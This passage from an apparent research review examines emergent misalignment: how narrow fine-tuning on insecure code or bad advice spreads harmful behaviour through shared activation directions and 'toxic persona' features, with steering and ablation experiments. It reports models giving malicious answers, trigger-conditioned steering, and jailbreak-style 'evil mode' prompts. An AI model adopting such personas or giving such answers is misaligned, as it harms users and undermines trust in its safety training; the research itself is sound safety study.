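where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If the updated layer now receives a different input x′, its output differs from before by

ΔW x′ = −η (x·x′) d

The shift always lies along the line of d. The new input x′ affects only the shift's size and sign, through the dot product x·x′. The step therefore acts on x′ like a steering vector −d with strength η(x·x′).

The same holds for a whole training run. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) write a trained linear layer's output for a new input as its output before training plus the sum of all the training error signals, each weighted by the dot product of its training input with the new input. They note that the mathematics dates from the 1960s. If the new input is at right angles to every training input, training does not change the layer's output for it.

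When error signals are summed over many examples, a part they all share can dominate the total even if it is small in each example. Suppose each of 6,000 signals consists of a common part of length 1 and a random part of length 10, and all the overlaps are equal. The common parts add up to 6,000, while the random parts mostly cancel and add up to about 775.

### What sets the direction of the shift

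Let v be the direction of a trait, and let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Adding a small amount ε of v to the output changes the loss by about ε(d·v). If this lowers the loss, d·v is negative, and the training step moves the output towards the trait. So a step on insecure code pushes a model towards malice at that layer only if steering the model towards malice there would have made the insecure code more likely.

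The step also moves the output along every other direction that makes the code more likely. These might include carelessness or the style of a beginner's program, and malice has no special role in the calculation.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error signal at the top of a language model is a weighted sum of token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens. The weight of the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave it, and the weight of every other token is its probability. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2, its weight is −0.8, and the update pushes the output strongly towards it. At a probability of 0.99, the weight is only −0.01. Most of the signal from an insecure program should therefore come from the tokens where the program differs from what the model would have written.

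This vector also reaches the earlier MLP layers through the residual stream. But the embedding of a token in a vulnerable line of code has no obvious connection with malice. Any component along a trait direction more plausibly comes from the later layers, which add to the signal as it travels back through them. If those layers use a general direction to determine whether the model writes safe or unsafe code, the signal will have a component along that direction.

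### A toy example of overlap

A rank-one adapter adds (a·x)b to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input, so a determines how much of b each input receives. The numbers in this illustration are made up, not measured from a model. Assume that b is fixed along a trait direction and that fitting the training example requires a·x = 1.

In this example, the first entry of an activation represents something common to all chat prompts, the second represents coding requests, and the third represents open questions. The training prompt is x = (3, 1, 0) and an unrelated question is x′ = (3, 0, 1), so they overlap only in the first entry. The table shows the shortest gate that fits the training example and the shortest gate that also has no effect on the unrelated question.

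| Gate a | Shift on x | Shift on x′ | Length of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| About (0.16, 0.53, −0.47) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The first gate passes 90% of the shift to the unrelated question. The second gate is narrow, but it is 2.3 times as long because it must rely on the small entries that distinguish the two prompts. If the two inputs have cosine similarity c, the narrow gate is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the broad one. Here c = 0.9. The ratio would be only 1.15 at c = 0.5 and about 7 at c = 0.99.

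If a starts at zero and x is the only training input, gradient descent produces the broad gate, because every step adds a multiple of x to a. The narrow gate fits the training example no better, so its loss is no lower unless the data include x′ or a similar input.

Even then, the narrow gate takes longer to learn. Suppose the data include both prompts, with a target shift of 1 for x and 0 for x′, and training minimises the squared errors. Both shifts first move to about a half, because steps along the shared entry affect both prompts. The shifts then separate slowly, because the error in their difference shrinks at a nineteenth of the rate of the error in their sum.

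Real activations may well overlap this much. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a model's activations share a large component across all text, and this component makes the dot product of almost any two of them large.

### What the toy example leaves out

A language model has many layers, and training changes most of them together. The layers are also nonlinear, so a shift that is constant at one layer can have different effects in later layers depending on the prompt. The toy example fixes b along a trait direction, but in practice training determines both a and b. The example therefore can't show whether training would align b with a trait direction.

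A more general formula covers the many-layer case. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, takes it from work that Ren and Sutherland published in 2024:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the model's log-probabilities on x′ after one step of training on x with answer y. G is the error signal at the output, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how similarly the two prompts' scores respond to weight changes. It takes the place of the dot product, and for a single linear layer it reduces to x·x′. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that K stays fairly stable during training while G gradually changes. This gives some support to treating overlap as a property of the model and the prompts.

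The formula describes one small step, and longer training can behave differently. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates that start at right angles to safety-related directions in the weights can later curve towards them. Under its assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Finding no overlap at the first step therefore doesn't rule out an effect by the end of training.

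### Adapters that add a single vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what adapters add to activations after narrow training in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They used Gemma 3 12B and tasks that did not involve misalignment. In one task, the model learned to pick either the risky or the safe option in a series of unlabeled choices, and they then checked whether it described itself as risky or safe.

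The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on one layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1. Although the adapter had 64 directions available, it used essentially one, which was the same for both texts.

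The researchers also trained steering vectors without any adapter. On the tasks without a hidden trigger, these vectors generalised as well as the adapters or better. Vectors they extracted from the adapters by averaging also worked, but less reliably. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where trained steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning in most cases and low-rank adapters usually closed the remaining gap.

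Training fewer layers had broader effects in one experiment. Wang, Engels and colleagues used examples to teach the model an unnamed numerical function. With adapters on all layers, the model learned the examples but couldn't describe the function. With an adapter on a single early or middle layer, it could. The researchers think the single-layer adapter probably avoids overfitting. This fits the idea that a narrow solution needs more capacity than a small adapter has, although they did not measure the size of either solution.

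A model could have the same vector added to its activations on every prompt and still misbehave on only some of them. The researchers trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Although they added the vector every time, it worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what later attention heads respond to, so it affects behaviour only when the trigger is present.

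### Traces on unrelated text

The same kind of shift appears in models with emergent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between the fine-tuned model and its original.

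The average difference carried recognisable information about the training data. When a model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, amplifying the difference made it write about high-growth stocks. At least part of the shift therefore reflected the topic of the training data, so a constant shift is not evidence of a constant change in character.

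Minder and colleagues then tested why training produces the shift. They took models trained on documents containing false facts and reset their activations along the shift to the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting the training documents. Two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear. The shift therefore lowers the training loss but makes predictions of other text worse, which training did not penalise.

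The researchers also mixed up to 80,000 ordinary, unrelated documents into the 40,000 training documents, which meets the toy example's condition for a narrow solution. Adding 4,000 weakened the traces substantially, and with 80,000 the effect of steering with the difference was close to the baseline. One model also learned the training facts less well, so some of the reduction may reflect weaker learning rather than a narrower solution. These experiments used the false-fact models, so they don't show directly that the same mixture would prevent misalignment.

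Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training. The constant shift seems characteristic of training on data that all have something in common.

### A vector trained on one example

A steering vector trained on insecure code is a cleaner test of direction because it has no gate. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan showed in 2025 that vectors that steer a model towards vulnerable code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated open questions, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026).

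The experiment left the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model unchanged. It used gradient descent to adjust a vector added to the model's activations so that the model became more likely to write a specific piece of malicious code. One such piece would have given an attacker remote control of a computer. The vector alone often made the model refuse, so the experiment added a second vector that suppressed refusal.

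The steered model then answered eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' study. It gave harmful answers much more often than the unsteered model, including some with the phrase "Resistance is futile". The vector against refusal had a much smaller effect alone, so weaker refusal does not explain most of the result.

A single example was enough to find a direction with broad effects, which supports the idea that the error signal from malicious code has a component along such a direction. But the vector acted on every prompt by design, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weight update would spread to other prompts in the same way. The code was also more obviously malicious than the code in Betley and colleagues' data, and less obvious examples did not seem to work in informal trials.

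The vector's effect also depended on its strength. At lower strengths, the model's answers to a question about ruling the world contained mostly general signs of misalignment, while at higher strengths they contained more words about hacking. The vector seems to have had both a general component and one specific to the code, and the balance between their effects changed as strength increased.

### Adapters on a single layer

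An adapter restores the gate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment persists even with a single rank-one adapter. As in the toy example, that adapter's effect on an unrelated question depends entirely on how much the question opens the gate.

Other researchers trained larger adapters on the insecure code, each on a single layer of a 64-layer Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. Adapters on layers 21 and 41 produced strong misalignment, one on layer 31 produced a moderate amount, and one on layer 51 produced almost none. All of them made the model less coherent.

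To test whether the adapters worked like steering vectors, the researchers recorded how each rank-32 adapter shifted the activations on an unrelated task. They averaged the most consistent shifts and added the resulting vector to the original model's activations. The vectors from layers 21, 31 and 41 produced misaligned answers, but only when multiplied by about 150, 35 and 20, respectively. When steering matched the adapters' level of misalignment, it produced less coherent text than the adapters did.

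An adapter on one layer can affect the model only through the vectors it adds there. If the average of those vectors does not reproduce the adapter's effect, it must leave something out. The adapter may add larger vectors on some tokens than on others, or different vectors on the test questions than on the task used for extraction. The researchers conclude that misalignment probably does not reduce to a single vector at a single layer.

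The adapter at layer 51 shifted activations in a very consistent direction, but neither it nor the extracted vector caused noticeable misalignment. A consistent shift spreads a trait only if later layers still use that direction to control the trait.

### Vectors from fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code without confining the adapters to one layer. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests, without the answers. They used the average difference between the two versions' activations at each layer as the steering vector.

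They added these vectors, at three times their natural size, to a few layers of the original model while it read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. They then tested the model on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT answers that an automated judge rated as both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vectors added |
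|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vectors increased harmful answers in every model, while vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The average shift on coding requests therefore contains something that also affects answers to requests about crime, disinformation and other topics.

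But the steered models differed from the fine-tuned ones in some ways. In Gemma and Llama, the amplified vectors increased harmful answers on this test, although fine-tuning had not. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the fine-tuned model's harmful answers contained far more stray code than the steered model's.

The effect also depended on how much the vectors were amplified. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the vectors at their natural size produced harmful answers 0.3% of the time. At 2.5 times that size the rate was 37.4%, and at five times it was zero, because almost all the text was incoherent. At three times the natural size, the rate was 12.8% in this experiment but 23.3% in the main comparison, so the results seem sensitive to other settings too.

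Adding the vectors at their natural size most closely matches what fine-tuning does, but the result is far below the fine-tuned model's 19.8%. The comparison puts the vectors at some disadvantage, because the researchers added them at only a few layers, while fine-tuning changed the network more widely. Still, the experiment shows only that amplifying the shift can cause broad harm, not that the shift explains the harm fine-tuning causes.

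Cao and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, but their tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats weaker refusal and emergent misalignment as distinct failures. A vector that only suppressed refusal could produce much of the pattern in the table. The vector trained on one example is better evidence of emergent misalignment, because its tests included no harmful requests.

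### Measuring overlap

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between training and test prompts more directly. The researchers fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the activations on the training prompts and on hundreds of other questions, looking only at the prompts, not the answers.

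Training shifted the middle layer's activations within much the same space on the test questions as on the training prompts. The researchers took the 128 directions along which the training prompts' shifts varied most and used them, together with the average shift, to reconstruct the shift on each test question. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and actual shifts typically had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9. However, 128 directions can fit a far wider range of shifts than a single steering vector can.

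They then tested whether overlap before fine-tuning predicted similarity afterwards. For each test question, they calculated how much of its original activation lay within the main directions of the training prompts' activations. This overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the question's shift, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. The figure for the training directions fell to 26% at the final layer, and was 25% in the middle layer when they averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

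This is good evidence for the overlap condition at one point in the network, though it comes from three combinations of model and data within one model family. It also shows how activations move, not whether the answers become harmful. In separate tests, the questions' activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterward.

Overlap can also come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the original model's representations make the spread predictable, but finds that a simple distance measure does not predict how misalignment changes when someone paraphrases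 a prompt or appends random tokens. A single overlap score is therefore unlikely to be enough to predict behaviour on a particular question.

### The search for a narrower solution

Zhang and colleagues also looked for training runs that fitted the narrow task equally well but caused less misalignment. They trained a model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules, which might lead to different solutions. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

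On their larger sets of questions, the biggest such difference was about 1.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. On a set of 24 questions it was 16 or 17 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to the small sample. Runs that fitted the financial advice more closely were generally more misaligned, whichever schedule they used.

The toy example predicts this result. A learning-rate schedule changes how training moves towards a solution, but it adds no unrelated prompts on which the model should stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training does not easily find a narrow solution, but not how large or stable a narrow solution would be if the training data required one.

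Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly sound, so some of the change may come from further training weakening earlier safety training rather than from movement towards a bad trait.

### When a shared direction implies broad effects

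Together, the arithmetic and the experiments suggest that narrow training will spread a group of traits through a shared direction if four conditions hold:

1. Moving activations along the direction changes those traits on unrelated prompts, at a strength and in layers that training reaches.
2. Moving along it also makes the training answers more likely, consistently enough for the effect to add up across examples.
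3. The activations for unrelated prompts overlap substantially with those for the training prompts.
4. The training data contain little that would penalise the shift on unrelated prompts.

If the second condition fails, nothing in training favors the direction, however many traits it controls. If the third fails, the shift stays within the task. The fourth depends on how developers choose the data. Betley and colleagues' data met it because all 6,000 examples were coding tasks.

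At the end of 2024, researchers had good evidence that the first condition held for refusal, but not that any direction controlled malice across unrelated subjects. They also had the theory behind the other conditions, since the formula for a linear layer was decades old and Ren and Sutherland had published the version for language models that year.

The early studies of trait directions did not measure the second condition for insecure code. The closest work was on safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes studies from 2024 and 2025 that attributed the safety damage from harmless datasets to a few examples whose gradients conflicted with safety-related directions in the weights. It finds that such conflicts are enough to damage safety but are not necessary, because datasets without them did comparable damage.

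Researchers also had not measured the overlap between coding requests and open questions. Lee and colleagues had found a consistent shift across prompts after training against toxicity, but all of those prompts invited toxic text. Researchers could have measured the overlap using only an existing model's activations on two sets of prompts. To test the second condition, they could have steered a model towards malice and checked whether insecure code became more likely.

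## Whether narrow fine-tuning strengthens personas the model already had

If narrow training moves a model along a direction that controls many kinds of bad behaviour, comparing its activations before and after training should reveal that direction. From 2025, researchers made such comparisons in models that were already misaligned. Many of the directions they found seem to represent personas, or characters that combine several traits, whereas most earlier steering work looked for one trait at a time.

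Joshi and colleagues had already used personas to explain truthfulness in 2023, and Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation of emergent misalignment. In their account, a model learns many personas during pre-training, including malicious ones. Training on bad answers strengthens the malicious personas because they make those answers more likely, and the model then shows the rest of their behaviour.

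### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with fine-tuned versions of itself. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model's activations, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and calculate how much each feature's average activation changed.
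2. Rank the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it becomes misaligned, and subtract the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether they recover.
4. Interpret the features with the strongest effects by reading the texts on which they are most active.

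For each feature, they used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, which produced a final list of ten features. Each feature's number is its rank in the second step, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase. It had the strongest effect on misalignment, and none of the nine features with larger increases made the final list. The size of a feature's increase was therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

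The researchers chose feature #10 before interpreting it, so its malicious-sounding content did not influence their choice. But the method could only detect changes in features that the base model already had. If fine-tuning also created new directions, the autoencoder would probably have missed them.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, gives three examples: a German airman in the Second World War boasting about firing on a crowd, a schemer in fan fiction, and a character promoting a surefire way to seduce women.

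In chat data, the feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produces misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Together, this evidence supports the feature's name better than the pre-training examples alone would.

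Subtracting the direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. It almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but only partly in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short. OpenAI calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning, which can change behaviour more subtly.

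Further evidence for personas comes from models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. In their reasoning, models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned a persona other than ChatGPT more often than those rewarded for correct advice. One model referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than an example answer, so the researchers suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already has.

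Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing safety training can't be the main cause of the effect.

### Several personas

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Feature #89 is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on satire in reported speech and #55 on sarcastic characters in fiction. The directions of these features and #10 are more similar to one another than those of random features, but they are not duplicates.

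The features also affect behaviour differently. Steering with #10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while steering with #31 reduced its accuracy. Fine-tuned models differed in similar ways. Those trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in #55 and gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

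These results support a weaker form of the second link, the claim that several traits share a direction. A persona feature changes several behaviours together, but which behaviours change depends on the feature. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mixture of these features that depends on the training data.

### Helpful-assistant features

Wang and colleagues first focused on features that became more active. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the 1,000 features that weakened most after training on bad advice. Several of these are active on explanations, practical advice or the answers in question-and-answer pages.

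The feature that weakened most, #-1, is most active on explanatory text written for a general audience. In chats, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is more active than any other feature. Adding it back reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model and left less than 1% of answers incoherent. The other features that reduced misalignment all made the models less coherent.

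Many of the features that best restored alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when the researchers subtracted them in the original model. The toxic persona feature and similar ones could both cause misalignment and restore alignment.

This asymmetry is hard to explain if a single axis runs from helpful assistant to malicious character. On a single axis, moving away from the assistant is the same as moving towards the malicious character, so equal steps should have the same effect. Two separate quantities could explain the results better. Suppose a malicious persona has strength p and the assistant persona has strength h, neither of which can be negative, and that

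misalignment = max(0, p − h)

The table uses made-up numbers to show how this would work.

| State of the model | p | h | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, assistant persona suppressed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, malicious persona added | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned, assistant persona restored | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, malicious persona removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

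In this example, the assistant persona protects against a malicious persona, but its absence does not create one. The follow-up interprets the results similarly, and speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona also suppresses its default one. The experiments covered only one layer, so the two kinds of feature might still act through a common mechanism later in the network.

Because of this asymmetry, if adding a direction makes a misaligned model behave well in another steering experiment, this does not show that losing that direction caused the misalignment.

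### Persona features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers in the same field. Comparing the two versions cancels out changes that come only from the topic.

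Training on the harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35.00%, while the rate after training on good answers never exceeded 0.42%. Each rate comes from 240 answers to eight open-ended questions.

The researchers then examined the 200 features that had strengthened most and the 200 that had weakened most in each comparison. Most seemed unrelated to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, the same themes recurred in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had strengthened, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had weakened.

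Vetter and colleagues chose 25 to 39 candidate features per model based on their descriptions, and added each feature's direction to a model trained on good answers. The table shows how many candidates caused misalignment and compares the strongest candidate's effect with that of fine-tuning. It includes only steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
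|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The fine-tuning figures are the maximums from the paper's full results. The paper's summary gives lower maximums for Llama and Qwen, and the lower Llama figure makes that model's best feature appear stronger than fine-tuning.

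The feature behind the 62% figure resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. It activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and steering with it made Gemma 3 describe itself as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. Other effective features had different themes, including world domination and rigid ideas about gender.

To check whether any strengthened feature would have worked, the researchers steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists. In the three smaller models, for which they report results, a random feature's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen candidates. So most of the features that fine-tuning strengthens have little effect on misalignment, at least when tested one at a time. The 62% figure is the best result from many features and strengths, so it doesn't show how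 strong such features usually are.

Vetter and colleagues also restored features that fine-tuning had weakened. Adding back a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced the misalignment rate of Llama's medical model from 22.92% to 1.67%. In Gemma 2, adding back a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the rate from 27.50% to 1.25%. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that restoring an assistant feature can realign a model. Vetter and colleagues do not report whether suppressing these features causes misalignment.

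### Tracing the features to web text

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kind of text that might have produced these features. The developers have not published the models' pre-training data, so the researchers used one million web documents from an open collection instead. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by how active the feature was on them.

Some features were most active on descriptions of villains, often from fan sites, or on text about domination and control. Others were active on sarcasm or ways to get around restrictions, across many topics. So the features may reflect a character or tone as much as any harmful subject.

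This evidence is correlational, because a feature can be active on a document that played no part in forming it. A direct test would require adding documents that activate the feature to the pre-training data, or removing them, which the researchers lacked the resources to do. Instead, they fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 documents, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

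This did not make the models broadly misaligned. Even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Training on these pairs gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of up to 10.42%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Training on pairs inspired by random documents gave 3.96% at the same learning rate.

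Both the content of the documents and the way it was presented therefore mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that the persona already exists and the synthetic pairs attach it to the assistant's role. Human-written text may be too unlike an assistant's replies to do this. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effects of other properties of text written by a language model.

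Changing how pre-training data portrays AI may not be enough to prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pre-trained on different portrayals of AI. All four, including one whose data had extra examples of aligned AI, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad-advice datasets. If malicious personas come largely from fiction, opinion pieces and accounts of human behaviour, changing only the text about AI would leave most of their sources in place.

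### Damage to the model's ability to play characters

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente suggest instead that narrow training damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and portray them consistently. To test this, they have models answer a questionnaire about moral values as different characters, and measure how much the answers vary between characters and within each one.

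The two explanations are compatible, because a model could lose some of this ability while a malicious persona grows stronger. But loss of ability alone does not easily explain how quickly researchers can reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. Such brief training seems more likely to bring back an existing persona than to rebuild a lost ability.

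### Removing a direction during training

Steering a finished model can show that a direction controls misalignment, but not that fine-tuning relies on it. To test that, researchers have to intervene during training. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses PCA or sparse autoencoders to find directions, then removes chosen ones from the model's activations during training but not during testing. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

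Drake and Eberstadt applied the method to a single persona direction. They computed it as a difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers, then trained a general 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code with a low-rank adapter. Without intervention, 4.75% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the persona direction throughout training reduced this to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%.

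With 800 answers in each condition, these rates correspond to about 38, 13 and 35 misaligned answers. The comparison with a random direction makes it unlikely that the reduction came from interference with training. But each result comes from one training run, and some misalignment remained. The model still learned the narrow task about as well as the control, writing insecure code in 8.0% of coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the control.

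In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a much larger effect by removing a subspace (a set of several directions). Nadaf used low-rank training to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice. Removing the subspace throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

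However, the model also no longer learned to give the bad advice. Its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that this score is not independent of the misalignment measure, since both come from ratings of how aligned the answers are. Even so, the result may mean that the subspace is needed to learn any reckless behaviour, in which case removing it stops the model from learning the bad advice at all, not just from generalising it.

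The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third. By then, the fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce bad answers, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

Nadaf also tried to block the subspace in the weights by preventing the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along it. Misalignment was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Training may have produced the same activations less directly, for example through small changes across earlier layers like those Lee and colleagues had observed.

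### Steering away from the persona

Drake and Eberstadt also tried subtracting a persona vector during training, which had the opposite effect. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. In one run, subtracting the vector raised misalignment from 24.0% to 51.2%. Across three runs, the average rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

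Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose fitting the training answers requires a reading of 1 along the persona direction, and the weights supply whatever the steering does not:

reading = contribution of the weights + steering

If the steering is −1, training raises the weights' contribution to 2. When the steering is turned off for testing, the reading is therefore 2, twice what ordinary training would have produced. If the steering is +1, the weights need to contribute nothing, so the reading is 0 once the steering is off.

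The second case is the idea behind preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training reduces the pressure on the weights to shift toward that trait.

Removal differs from both kinds of steering because it sets the reading to zero regardless of what the weights contribute. At the layers where removal is applied, changing that contribution can't reduce the loss, so training creates no pressure to increase it.

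Drake and Eberstadt compare their two experiments and argue that acting against a persona direction helps when the training data are covertly harmful, as with insecure code, but can backfire when the harm is overt, as with bad medical advice. The experiments do not establish this, because they also differed in model size, training method and type of intervention. Nadaf's removal experiment also used overtly bad advice, but it eliminated misalignment. Whether the direction is subtracted or removed may therefore matter more than which training data are used.

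### Fine-tuning that does not strengthen the persona

The second condition for a shared direction to spread misalignment was that moving along it made the training answers more likely. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in the 32-billion-parameter model by shifting its activations towards the persona before any fine-tuning and measuring the change in loss. The loss fell at a rate of 0.52 per unit of steering on insecure code and 0.37 on secure code. Steering in a random direction hardly changed the loss.

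Moving towards the persona therefore makes insecure code more likely, as the account requires. But much of this increase is not specific to insecure code, and the measurement alone would not have shown whether training would move the model towards the persona.

In the same model, training all the weights on the same insecure code did not produce broad misalignment. After full training, 0.34% of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.41% after training a rank-32 adapter. The average shift in activations had a cosine similarity with the persona direction of about −0.10 after full training and 0.11 after adapter training. Full training on secure code also shifted activations slightly away from the persona, so the insecure code did not cause this shift.

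Smaller adapters had broader effects. In a separate series of single runs, misalignment was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut, and that larger changes to the weights make this shortcut unnecessary.

This pattern does not hold for every model or dataset. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also note that Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. In 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, adapters trained on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank. An existing persona direction is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, because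 the model, the data and the training method also affect it.

### When researchers could have found these directions

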